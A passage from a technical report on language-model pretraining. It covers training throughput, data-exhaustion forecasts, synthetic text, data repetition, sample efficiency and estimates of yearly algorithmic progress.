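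These are open-weight models, and the largest closed ones may use more. We can estimate a rough ceiling from compute. If developers keep to about 20 tokens per parameter, the compute rule gives D = √(20C/6). If the largest models of 2026 use 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, as guessed in the previous section, that would be 66 trillion tokens. A sparse or deliberately overtrained model could use several times more, but only an extreme one would reach 440 trillion.

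The same formula shows why training data was unlikely to keep growing 3.7-fold a year. Data should grow with the square root of compute, so if compute grows fivefold a year, data should grow about 2.2-fold. If data grew 3.7-fold instead, the number of parameters could grow only 1.35-fold.

### Tokens per second

Dividing the speed of the whole cluster by the operations needed per token gives the processing rate:

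tokens per second = chips × peak speed × utilisation / (6 × active parameters)

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, is a useful historical case. Its developer, the Chinese company DeepSeek, reported that 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips needed about 3.7 days per trillion tokens. The model has 37 billion active parameters, and an H800 has the same 16-bit peak speed as an H100. At 35% utilisation, the formula gives

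2,048 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.35 / (6 × 3.7 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 3.2 million tokens per second

or 3.6 days per trillion. The reported 3.7 days corresponds to 3.1 million tokens per second and a utilisation of 34%. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in an 8-bit format, though, and measured against the chip's 8-bit peak the same run reached only 17%.

Arcee trained Trinity Large, which has 13 billion active parameters, on 17 trillion tokens using 2,048 Nvidia B300 chips, according to Sirovatka and colleagues. Arcee's Lucas Atkins told VentureBeat that pretraining took 33 days, and The Decoder reports the same. That is an average of 6.0 million tokens per second, or about a trillion every two days.

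Each chip performed 2.3 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. VentureBeat describes the B300 as roughly twice as fast as the previous generation, which puts its 16-bit peak near 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second and utilisation at about 11%. Part of the shortfall probably comes from the hardware, which was so new that chips failed intermittently and some versions of the training software ran slowly on it. The 33 days may also include interruptions. The model's design also contributes, because the chips must store and move far more of its 400 billion parameters than any one token uses.

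The same arithmetic works for other models with published chip-hours. The table uses figures from *Buy versus Build an LLM* for Apertus-70B and Olmo 3.1, and from Meta for Llama 3.1.

| Model | Chips | Active parameters | Tokens per second | Per chip | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | About 16,000 H100s | 405 billion | 2.2 million | 140 | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2,048 H800s | 37 billion | 3.1 million | 1,530 | 34% |
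| Olmo 3.1 32B | 1,024 H100s | 32 billion | 1.3 million | 1,230 | 24% |
| Apertus-70B | 4,096 H200s | 70 billion | 2.8 million | 690 | 30% |
| Trinity Large | 2,048 B300s | 13 billion | 6.0 million | 2,910 | 11% |

Llama 3.1 had by far the most chips but processed fewer tokens per second than DeepSeek-V3, because each token passed through eleven times as many parameters. A high token rate can therefore come from a large cluster or from a model that uses few parameters per token.

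A person who reads 250 words a minute for 16 hours a day gets through 240,000 words, or about 300,000 tokens. Trinity Large's cluster processed 20 days' worth of that reading every second, and 70 years' worth in about 21 minutes. Reading all the text processed in the run would take that person 155,000 years. These figures compare only the amount of text, and a person learns much more from each word than a model does.

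### What limits the rate

Training updates a model's parameters after each batch of text. Each update starts from the parameters that the previous one produced, so a developer can't compute different updates in parallel. Trinity Large's batches held about 101 million tokens at first and 134 million after the first 4.9 trillion tokens. Its training run took roughly 139,000 updates of about 20 seconds each. If no update could take less than one second, the run would need at least 39 hours on any number of chips.

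To finish sooner, a developer can put more text into each update or complete each update faster. The critical batch size limits the first option. Kaplan and colleagues describe the trade-off with a relation that can be written as two formulas, where B is the batch size and B_crit the critical one:

updates needed = minimum updates × (1 + B_crit/B)

tokens needed = minimum tokens × (1 + B/B_crit)

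| Batch size | Updates, relative to minimum | Tokens, relative to minimum |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of critical | 11 | 1.1 |
| Critical | 2 | 2 |
| Ten times critical | 1.1 | 11 |

Increasing the batch from the critical size to ten times that size cuts the number of updates by less than half but multiplies the tokens used by 5.5. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiments, the critical size doubled with every 13% fall in loss, so larger batches become worthwhile later in a run. Some training methods also tolerate larger batches than others, which is partly why Sirovatka and colleagues chose one called Muon.

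*K2-Horizon*, from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, tested its batch size before training a model with 375 billion parameters. It had planned to use 67 million tokens per batch, close to DeepSeek-V3's 63 million. In three small models with proportionally smaller batches, halving the batch lowered the final training loss by 2.7% to 5.1%. On held-out text, two models improved by only 1.1% and 0.4%, and the third got 0.1% worse. *K2-Horizon* still halved the batch, which doubled the number of updates from about 225,000 to 450,000.

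Communication between chips limits how fast each update can run. Chips usually work on separate slices of the batch, then pool their results before the next update. Adding chips makes each slice smaller, but much of the data to exchange stays the same. At its final batch size, Trinity Large gave each chip about 65,000 tokens per update. A four-month run of Grok 4's size would need about 120,000 H100s, and splitting Trinity Large's batch across that many chips would leave each with 1,100 tokens.

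Good engineering can postpone this problem. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models on Aurora* (2026) reports about 90% scaling efficiency from 384 to 12,288 processor tiles on a US supercomputer, so 32 times the hardware gave roughly 29 times the speed. Mixture-of-experts models are harder to run efficiently because each token must be sent to the right parts of the network. In matched comparisons of small models, *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) found that going from one expert to 32 lowered average utilisation from 35.7% to 22.0% and raised the chip-hours needed by a median of 69%.

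Failures also slow training. The 375-billion-parameter K2 run had repeated jumps in loss, and its engineers returned to an earlier saved version 40 times. The longest step back discarded 4,217 updates, or 141 billion processed tokens. A rate calculated from the published token count and total running time already accounts for this lost time, unlike one measured over an hour without failures.

### Why small models get so many tokens

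Developers now train models, especially small ones, on far more than the 20 tokens per parameter that suit a fixed *training* budget. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) describes current practice as reaching 2,000 tokens per parameter. The smaller DeepSeek-V4 model was trained on about 2,500 tokens per active parameter, and the 3.7-billion-parameter K2 model on about 5,900 per parameter.

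The reason is the cost of using a model after training. Generating a token takes about 2N operations, so a model half the size costs half as much every time someone uses it. The refitted scaling law shows the price of that saving. Each row below reaches the same loss as Chinchilla:

| Parameters | Tokens needed | Tokens per parameter | Training compute | Compute per generated token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
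| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| 35 billion | 3.6 trillion | 104 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| 20 billion | 16 trillion | 810 | 3.3 | 0.29 |
| 15 billion | 76 trillion | 5,100 | 12 | 0.21 |

Halving the model's size requires 30% more training compute, an increase of about 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP, but saves 7 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per generated token. The total saving equals the extra training compute after 2.5 trillion tokens. According to Villalobos and colleagues, OpenAI reportedly generated 100 billion words a day in 2024. At that rate, generating 2.5 trillion tokens takes 20 days.

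The savings run out as the model shrinks. Under this law, a model with fewer than about 11 billion parameters could never match Chinchilla's loss, because its size penalty alone would be too large. The bottom rows are also less certain than the top ones, because they apply the law at ratios far from those normally used to fit it. A developer may still have reason to accept such ratios, because a model for a phone has to fit in the phone's memory, however much compute the training takes.

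Overtraining also uses up text sooner. Villalobos and colleagues consider a model with five times the optimal ratio of tokens to parameters, which needs √5, or about 2.2, times as much data for the same training compute.

### How much human text exists

Villalobos and colleagues estimate the stock of public text by multiplying the number of web pages, the text per page and the tokens per byte. They put Google's index at 250 billion pages, with about 7,000 bytes of plain text each and four bytes per token:

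250 billion × 7,000 / 4 ≈ 440 trillion tokens

The full calculation, which draws each input from a range of values, gives a median of 510 trillion. The 95% interval is wide, from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion, mostly because nobody outside Google knows the size of the index.

They then adjust for quality and repetition. Studies of filtering suggest that developers can use 10% to 40% of web text without much loss of quality, and repeated passes make each usable token as useful as about 3 to 5 fresh ones. Multiplying by the geometric mean of each range gives 510 trillion × 0.2 × 3.9, or about 400 trillion tokens, which matches the paper's "effective stock". Only about 100 trillion of these are distinct, usable text, and the rest comes from counting repeated passes. A shorter summary of the same work gives 300 trillion for the effective stock.

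The stock of text grows slowly. Google's index seems to have stayed roughly the same size for a decade, while the text on an average page and the number of internet users each grow 2% to 4% a year. Villalobos and colleagues estimate total growth of 0% to 10% a year. Kim and colleagues use 3% a year, compared with fourfold annual growth in pretraining compute. The exact rate hardly affects the forecast, because growth of 20% a year instead of 10% for ten years would add about as much text as one year's growth in demand.

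### When models might use all of it

Villalobos and colleagues project demand for training data from datasets of about 10 trillion tokens in 2024, averaging two projections. One extends the historical growth of 2.4 times a year, and the other derives data (D) from projected compute (C) with the formula D = √(20C/6). Demand reaches the stock of 400 trillion tokens in 2028 in the median case, with a range from 2026 to 2032. The first projection alone gives nearly the same median date, since growing from 10 to 400 trillion tokens at 2.4 times a year takes 4.2 years. Overtraining by a factor of five makes the date a year earlier.

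If the largest datasets had grown 2.4 times a year, they would have reached about 90 trillion tokens by the end of 2026. The largest credible disclosed figure is still Qwen3's 36 trillion. Restarting the projection from that figure puts full use of the available data in 2029, as does starting from the 66 trillion guessed for closed models and assuming growth of 2.2 times a year. The early end of the range now looks wrong, because full use in 2026 would have required a training run with about eleven times as much data as any that a developer has credibly disclosed.

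Developers of open models may nevertheless have reached a data limit already. Most open web datasets come from Common Crawl, a public archive that Villalobos and colleagues estimate at 130 trillion tokens. If 10% to 40% of that is usable, it contains 13 to 52 trillion distinct tokens, and the datasets of recent open models mostly fall in that range. A shortage of easily available good text would explain why their token counts stopped growing, although limited compute could also explain it. The forecast date is when models would use the entire stock of text, and developers run short of the best and most accessible text long before then.

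### Synthetic text

Developers have responded by having models write training data. About 10 trillion of the tokens prepared for *K2-Horizon* are synthetic. The company DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion of the 20 trillion tokens in Trinity Large's training mix: about 6.5 trillion of rephrased web text, 1 trillion in languages other than English and 0.8 trillion of code. The company selected good documents and had models rewrite them, for example as questions and answers or in the style of a lesson.

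If Trinity Large used synthetic text in the same proportion as the full mix, about 10 trillion of its 17 trillion tokens were not synthetic. K2's 22-trillion-token corpus had about 12 trillion non-synthetic tokens. Both amounts are below Llama 3's total of 15 trillion in 2024, so the growth in these datasets has come from synthetic text.

These models show that developers can train competitive systems with trillions of synthetic tokens, which was uncertain in 2024. Neither team trained an otherwise identical large model on human text alone, so their results don't measure how useful a synthetic token is compared with a human-written one. The K2 team chose its mix by predicting benchmark scores at full scale, and predicted scores were better with a large share of web text. Halfway through training its largest model, the team raised that share further. Rewriting a page adds few new facts, so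 training on rephrased text may be more like an extra pass over the original than training on new data.

The older evidence that Villalobos and colleagues review is mixed. When researchers repeatedly trained models on other models' output, the resulting text became more uniform and less realistic. Mixing in human text or making the synthetic text more diverse reduced the problem. Results were better in mathematics, programming and games, where a computer can check an answer before it enters the training set. AlphaGeometry, a geometry system, learned entirely from synthetic examples. Computers can't check ordinary prose this way, so developers have to rely on filters or another model's evaluation.

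The quantity of text, at least, is not an obstacle. At 100 billion words a day, OpenAI's models alone would generate about 46 trillion tokens a year. Paying people to write would be much slower and more expensive. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year and would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

### Images, video and private text

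Villalobos and colleagues convert the world's images into the equivalent of 300 trillion text tokens and its video into 1,350 trillion. Adding both to the 510 trillion tokens of raw web text would make the total 4.2 times as large. With demand growing 2.4 times a year, the added data would cover only 20 more months of growth, even if a token of video were as useful for training a language model as a token of text.

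That is doubtful, though other media can help. *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) finds that training on text and images together improves a model's abilities with both, and the model's developers mixed in a low ratio of images from the start. Step-3, another recent model, was trained on more than 20 trillion tokens of language and 4 trillion of mixed media, according to *Buy versus Build an LLM*. In proportions like these, images add to the text but don't replace much of it.

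Private text is the other large source. Social media platforms and messaging apps each hold on the order of a quadrillion tokens, and including them would delay the shortage by about a year and a half. Villalobos and colleagues doubt that developers could use most of this text, because it is split among several competing companies and much of it is low quality. Training on people's private messages would also seriously violate their privacy and probably lead to lawsuits.

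## Measuring how much a model learns from each token

When developers run short of new text, they can still improve a model by raising its sample efficiency. Kim and colleagues define a way to measure this for a developer with a fixed amount of text and unlimited compute:

1. Train on D tokens with the method under test. Try different model sizes, numbers of passes and settings, and keep the lowest loss on text left out of training.
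2. Train a baseline method on larger and larger amounts of text until it reaches the same loss. Call that amount D′.
3. Divide. The data gain is D′/D.

For example, *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) reached a loss of 2.987 with 100 million tokens. Its baseline reached 3.0026 with 1.2 billion tokens and 2.9668 with 1.4 billion. A loss of 2.987 is 44% of the way between those two, so the baseline would need about 1.29 billion tokens to match it, a data gain of 12.9. The baseline's curve is shallow here, so small errors in the loss affect the estimated gain. If the loss had been 2.997, the gain would have been 12.3.

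A badly tuned baseline causes larger errors. Several groups had reported that diffusion language models, which learn by filling in masked words, beat ordinary models when training text is scarce. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, reproduced this with 100 million tokens, getting a loss of 3.60 for the diffusion model and 3.88 for the ordinary one. They then trained both models with stronger weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every update and so discourages memorisation. The diffusion model's loss fell to 3.48 and the ordinary model's to 3.42, so the diffusion model no longer had an advantage.

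### Why larger models need fewer tokens

Under the refitted scaling law, a larger model's smaller size penalty leaves room for a larger data penalty, so it can match Chinchilla's loss with less text:

| Parameters | Tokens needed | Training compute, relative to Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1,400 billion | 1 |
| 140 billion | 790 billion | 1.1 |
| 280 billion | 540 billion | 1.5 |
| 700 billion | 390 billion | 2.8 |
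| Unlimited | 190 billion | – |

At this loss, increasing model size alone can't improve sample efficiency more than about 7.4-fold over Chinchilla. The true limit may be lower. The law adds the two penalties, so it predicts that a shortage of text raises every model's loss by the same amount, but in Xu and colleagues' experiments with 100 to 400 million tokens, the shortage raised larger models' loss more.

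Larger models seem to learn the same things in the same order as smaller ones, but from less text. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (Xia, Artetxe and colleagues, 2022) compared saved versions of OPT, a family of models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters that Meta trained on the same data. At equal perplexity, models of different sizes made similar predictions for individual tokens. After a tenth of its training, the 1.3-billion-parameter model had stopped improving on some tokens, and the larger models' predictions of those tokens had also levelled off. Perplexity also predicted performance on 74 multiple-choice tasks, regardless of model size. This evidence comes from a single family of models, but it supports using loss to compare sample efficiency across sizes.

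### What a second or tenth pass adds

The simplest way to get more out of scarce text is to train on it again. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of up to 9 billion parameters to find out how much this helps. One model of 8.7 billion parameters, trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens, ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than that of an identical model trained once on 178 billion unique tokens.

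They summarised their results with a formula for effective data, D_eff, the amount of fresh text that would be as useful as the repeated text:

D_eff = U × (1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−r/15)))

U is the number of unique tokens and r the number of passes after the first. The 15 is a fitted constant. With one unit of unique text, the formula gives:

| Passes | Equivalent fresh text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.97 |
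| 4 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 10.5 |
| 40 | 14.9 |
| Unlimited | 16 |

Too many passes over the same data raise the loss on new text, but the formula cannot represent this harm. It also gives repeated tokens the same value for every model size. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured this value directly by comparing each run with runs of the same model on fresh text. A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. After eight passes, the average repeated token was worth about 0.65 of a fresh one when the model processed 300 tokens per parameter, and nothing when it processed 5. The formula gives 0.80 in both cases.

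Chai and Xiong found that the extra loss from repetition depends mainly on one quantity:

z = extra passes × parameters / unique tokens

If two models each make four passes over a billion unique tokens, z is 0.3 for a model with 100 million parameters and 0.9 for one with 300 million. According to the fitted formula, repetition adds about 0.006 bits per byte to the smaller model's loss and 0.018 to the larger model's.

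If the amount of unique text stays fixed, larger models should be trained for fewer passes over it. In Chai and Xiong's runs, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. If the text grows in proportion to the model, the best number barely changes. This difference explains why earlier studies disagreed about whether large models tolerate repetition.

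How developers repeat the text matters too. Repeating one portion several times before moving to the next raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte compared with spreading the repeats out. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) isolates the damage from exact copies of selected documents. The effect of repetition also depends on the type of text. In *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026), two passes over Wikipedia did little harm, but heavier repetition did much worse than using the same amount of different text.

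Mixture-of-experts models, which include many recent large models, overfit faster than other models on repeated text, according to *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026). The common advice that four passes over the same text work almost as well as training on the same amount of new text therefore needs checking for these models.

### Regularisation and ensembles

Kim and colleagues tested how well a model could be trained on 200 million tokens of web text with no limit on compute. Conventional training reached a loss of 3.75 at best, after they tuned the model size and the number of passes over the data. They improved on this result in two steps.

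First, they raised weight decay to about 30 times the usual value for the largest models. Loss then kept falling as models grew, and the limit estimated from a fitted curve was 3.43, a data gain of 2.29. Second, they trained several models separately and averaged their predictions (ensembling). The extrapolated loss for infinitely many, infinitely large models was 3.17, a data gain of 5.17. The best ensemble they trained had five models of 1.4 billion parameters each and a data gain of 3.75.

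Running five models takes five times as much compute as running one. The group partly solved this by training a single small model on text generated by an ensemble, mixed with the original text. A model with 300 million parameters kept 83% of the improvement from an ensemble of eight models its size.

They also continued training an existing 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics. An ensemble trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three tests, compared with 39.2% for a single model trained on the full 73 billion. They report this as a 17.5-fold data gain. But the single model used the default settings, and reducing the batch size alone had raised the score of a model trained on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%. Some of the 17.5-fold gain therefore probably comes from comparing against an untuned baseline.

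Later work added smaller gains. Xu and colleagues had models predict the next token from partly masked text as well as from the original. On top of strong weight decay, this helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text. Mandal and colleagues saved many versions of a model during training, taught each new version partly from the previous one, and combined the versions' predictions with fitted weights. This produced the data gain of 12.9 in the example above.

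These methods use more compute to learn from less text. Mandal and colleagues' largest experiment made 960 passes over 100 million tokens, processing 96 billion in total, to match a baseline trained on 1.29 billion. If the baseline made only one pass over its text, that is about 75 times as much processing. A developer would accept this only when more text is unavailable or very expensive.

### Filtering and pre-pretraining

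Developers normally discard most web text as low-quality, so when text is scarce they have to repeat what remains. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, compared an unfiltered pool of 670 million tokens with five filtered versions, the strictest of which kept 2.1%, or about 14 million tokens. Filtered versions gave better results when compute was low, but with enough training, models of at least 330 million parameters did better on the unfiltered pool than on any of the five.

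The researchers predict that, with a pool of 240 trillion tokens, unfiltered text would start to beat text from one common filter at around 10³⁰ FLOP. This is 2,000 times the estimated training compute of Grok 4, and models would reach it around 2030 if training compute kept growing fivefold a year. Until then, moderate filtering looks more sensible. In *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, one pass over unfiltered text beat 32 passes over strictly filtered text, but moderate filtering was probably better than either.

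Another idea is to train a model on artificial patterns, such as nested brackets, before it sees any ordinary text. *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) found that this never beat spending the same compute on ordinary text. They reproduced an earlier 5.4% improvement in perplexity, but it disappeared when they changed how they set the model's initial parameters. With extra compute for the artificial patterns, models did improve at 50 and 100 million tokens of ordinary text, but that advantage was gone by a billion tokens.

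### Whether the gains hold at large scale

The largest data gains come from experiments far smaller than commercial training runs:

| Experiment | Unique tokens | Largest single model | Data gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 200 million | 1.4 billion parameters | 3.75 trained, 5.17 extrapolated |
| Xu and colleagues | 200 to 400 million | 1.4 billion parameters | About 1.3, beyond strong weight decay |
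| Mandal and colleagues | 100 million | 1.8 billion parameters | 12.9 |

Kim and colleagues repeated their experiment with up to 1.6 billion tokens. Their curves predict a roughly constant data gain at any scale, but each is fitted to only four dataset sizes. Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens are 22,500 times the largest of these, and the disappearing benefit of pre-pretraining shows how risky such an extrapolation can be. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a larger data-limited experiment, in which a 3-billion-parameter model processes a trillion tokens drawn from 50 billion unique ones. Llama 3 still used 300 times as much unique text. So far, at large scale, the evidence for a few repeated passes over the data is much stronger than the evidence for five- or tenfold data gains.

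### How a model absorbs a fact

Loss is an average over all kinds of predictions, so it doesn't show how many times a model must see a particular fact to learn it. To measure this, Chang, Park and colleagues inserted passages about invented people, places and events into the training data of a 7-billion-parameter model (*How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, 2024). They showed it some passages ten times, once every 100 updates, and tracked the probability it gave to the correct words.

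Each encounter raised the probability, which then fell until the next one. It fell quickly at first and more slowly later, losing a similar share of the original gain with each tenfold increase in the number of updates since the encounter. If encounters are too far apart, the model forgets each one before the next. This can explain why models know little about rare subjects even after training on trillions of tokens.

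A 7-billion-parameter model gained more from each encounter with a passage than one with 1 billion parameters. Versions of the model that had processed 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens gained about equally, so more pretraining didn't have the same effect. Models also forgot more slowly when the researchers paraphrased a passage each time instead of repeating it exactly.

*Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) reports that a 360-million-parameter model's accuracy on questions about invented facts rose quickly over the first 300 encounters with a fact and levelled off at around 1,000. Model size, wording and spacing all affect how many encounters a fact needs, and *LMEnt* (2025) finds that frequency alone doesn't determine which facts a model learns and forgets.

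A model that can no longer state a fact may still retain traces of it. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), a model learned facts from repeated statements. The facts it later failed to recall kept about 69% of their original gain in log-probability. When asked about them, the model usually gave the newest fact it had learned instead.

Loss can also improve while recall gets worse. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) describes a 1-billion-parameter model trained for 100 passes over new documents. Its factual recall peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed, while perplexity fell and levelled off. Measuring how well a model learns facts therefore requires testing recall as well as loss.

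### Storage in bits per parameter

The number of facts a model can hold also depends on its size. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies and calculated the minimum number of bits needed to store what the models had learned. Models held about 2 bits per parameter after training on each fact 1,000 times, and about 1 bit per parameter after 100 times.

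In these biographies, a birth date is one of 67,200 possibilities (12 months, 28 days and 200 years), so storing one takes log₂ 67,200, or about 16 bits. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, or about 870 million birth dates if the names took no space. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that 14 billion bits is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined.

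Uninformative text can reduce this capacity sharply. When seven eighths of the training tokens were junk, models that saw each fact 100 times stored 20 times less useful knowledge. When a special token marked the start of useful text, they stored half as much as they would have without the junk. Mohri and colleagues allowed much longer training and measured loss rather than stored facts, so their results on unfiltered text don't contradict this.

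Other tests give different capacities. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured about 3.6 bits per parameter using random strings, which contain no patterns to learn. A similar test in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found 0.78 bits per parameter for a different set of small models. Researchers also use such figures to estimate the size of closed models from the facts those models know. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter, which alone makes the size estimate uncertain by a factor of two.

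Capacity also limits how much a model can retain from each token on average. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could hold about 29 billion bits, or about one bit for every 520 tokens. It can't store most of its training text, so it has to learn patterns that help predict many passages.

### Comparison with people

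Stern and colleagues cite 50 to 100 million tokens as comparable to the amount of language people may learn from. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, 150,000 times the upper figure. Taken literally, this would mean that people learn language from that much less data, but the comparison is open to several objections.

One explanation is that evolution has already done much of the learning. People inherit brains suited to language, while a model starts with random parameters. However, the human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, which can encode at most about 6 billion bits. That is less than the capacity of the 8-billion-parameter model above, and most of the genome has nothing to do with language. Evolution could therefore have supplied an efficient way of learning, but not a large store of text.

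Children also see, touch and move, and adults respond to what they say. This gives them information about the world that a text-only model must infer from words. But children blind from birth still learn to speak fluently, so vision can't explain the whole difference.

The third objection is that the two learners end up knowing different things. A large model can write software, answer medical questions and translate between dozens of languages, and no child learns all of this from 100 million words. Developers also train models on more text than they need, because small models are cheaper to run. The factor of 150,000 therefore doesn't measure how much more text a model needs to match a child.

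A fairer test trains a model on as much language as a child gets. Mandal and colleagues' best system, trained on 100 million tokens, correctly answered 49% of a set of easy school science questions, where guessing would give about 25%. Most adolescents would do better. Even with hundreds of passes over the data and many models combined, current methods seem to learn less than people do from the same amount of language, but no one has a reliable figure for the difference.

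### One RL attempt and one page of text

A long RL attempt may earn only a mark for success or failure. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) calculates the most information that such marks can carry. If a fraction p of attempts succeed, the average per attempt is

−p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

The result of a pass-or-fail attempt carries an average of 1 bit of information when half the attempts succeed, 0.47 bits when 10% do and 0.08 bits when 1% do. A model therefore learns little per attempt from tasks it almost always fails or almost always solves.

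A 500-word page has about 700 tokens. Chinchilla's fitted loss is 1.97 nats (2.85 bits) per token, so the page contains about 2,000 bits that the model couldn't predict. In *Simple Recipe Works* (2026), a robot-control model trained on 50,000 attempts. If each attempt's reward carried one bit, the rewards together would carry as much information as 25 pages of text.

These totals don't measure how useful the information is. Most of the unpredictable detail on a page, such as the exact choice of words, doesn't help with a given task, whereas the reward in RL directly concerns success at it. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) compares what models store when they learn addition from worked examples with what they store when they learn it through RL. At equal accuracy, models trained on examples stored about 193 bits specific to the 2,000 training problems, and models trained with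 RL stored about 57. This roughly threefold difference is far smaller than the difference in the information available.

RL can therefore improve a skill efficiently even though it is a slow way to teach new facts.

### Learning from the prompt

A model can also learn from its prompt, without changing its parameters. If a user states a new fact there, the model can usually apply it after reading it once. Learning the same fact through training may take hundreds of encounters, and later training can make the model forget it.

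A model loses what it learned from a prompt once the text leaves its context, unless the developer stores the text or trains the model on it. A person can hear something once and remember it for years. Comparisons of how people and models learn should separate lasting memory from the immediate use of new information, because the gap is much larger for lasting memory.

### No measured yearly trend

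To find a yearly trend in sample efficiency, researchers would have to repeat the same test for several years with the same text and baseline. The closest test is Slowrun, the public challenge that Mandal and colleagues used. It fixes the data at 100 million tokens and leaves compute unlimited. Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reported a data gain of 10 in March, a few weeks into the challenge. By June, Mandal and colleagues had reached 12.9.

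The growth from March to June corresponds to a factor of 2.8 a year (1.29 to the fourth power). Measured from the start of the challenge, the annual factor would be in the billions. Neither is a credible trend, because the first gains came from applying known techniques, such as ensembling, to a new test. Kim and colleagues' 2025 result can't extend the series because it used different data and a different baseline.

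Estimates of software progress give yearly rates, but they measure savings in compute, and a method can save compute without helping the model learn more from each token. Sample efficiency has clearly improved in small experiments, but it has no measured yearly trend, so any trend assumed in a forecast is a guess.

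## Estimating how much less compute the same result needs each year

Developers can usually match last year's results with less training compute, because algorithms and data have both improved. Software progress is the factor by which the required compute falls each year. If reaching a given test score took 10²⁵ FLOP last year and takes 2.5 × 10²⁴ now, the factor is 4. Many papers call this "algorithmic progress", although it includes gains from better data.

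Effective compute combines this saving with the growth of training compute itself:

effective compute = training compute × gain from software progress since a base year

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP in the base year and increases training compute fivefold each year, while software progress cuts the compute needed for the same result to a third each year. After two years, the training run uses 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Getting the same result with base-year methods would take nine times as much, or 2.25 × 10²⁸ FLOP. This is the run's effective compute, which has grown 15-fold a year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) instead multiplies three annual factors: 1.5 for cheaper hardware, 2.5 for higher spending and 3 for better algorithms. The product is 11.25, which the paper rounds down to 10.

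Growth in training compute can be multiplied by software progress only if no gain is counted in both. Suppose a developer buys more chips, and utilisation drops from 60% to 40% because the chips spend more time waiting for each other. Engineers then bring it back to 60%. Counting their work as a 1.5-fold software gain would count the same gain twice, as *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* explains, because utilisation is already part of training compute. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed in 2025 that progress was about 4-fold a year. His figure seems to include some hardware gains, so multiplying it by compute growth would count those gains twice too.

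### A line through the cheapest models

The simplest method is to choose a test score, list the models that reached it with their release dates and training compute, and keep only those that used less compute than every earlier model on the list. The next step is to fit a straight line to the base-10 logarithm of their compute against release date. A slope of −1.2 per year means the required compute falls by a factor of 10^1.2, or about 16, each year.

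Aaron Scher did this for models from 2023 to 2025 in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from a US institute that studies risks from advanced AI. The scores came from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. These are some of the results:

| Minimum score | Models used for the line | Yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|---|
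| 20 | 8 | 9-fold |
| 25 | 7 | 210-fold |
| 35 | 5 | 26-fold |
| 45 | 6 | 30,000-fold |
| 50 | 2 | 2-fold |

The median over all twelve score levels is 16× a year. Scher's weighted average of the slopes is 57× a year, which the title rounds to "60×". Removing just the score level of 45 lowers that average to about 25×.

At that level, the line starts with Grok 3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score about a week later with far less compute, but training methods did not improve that much in a week. Even without Grok 3, the line falls about 3,000-fold a year. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, similarly notes that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the compute. Extending that ratio over a year gives a 5¹²-fold reduction in compute, or about 240 million-fold.

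The estimate depends on the chosen score even with more data. In Erdil and Besiroglu's *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), the compute needed to classify images with 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months, a factor of 2.9 a year. At 88% accuracy, it halved every 0.67 months, a factor of about 250,000 a year. Anyone using this method should report results for several scores and check how much each depends on a single model.

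Another problem is that the method counts only training compute. Scher compares two models from Alibaba, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The second came out 7.5 months later, used about a tenth of the training compute and scored higher. At that rate, the training compute needed for the same result falls by a factor of 10^(12/7.5), or about 40, each year. But the second model reasons at length before it answers, so it costs more to run despite its smaller size, and part of the compute saved in training is spent when the model is used.

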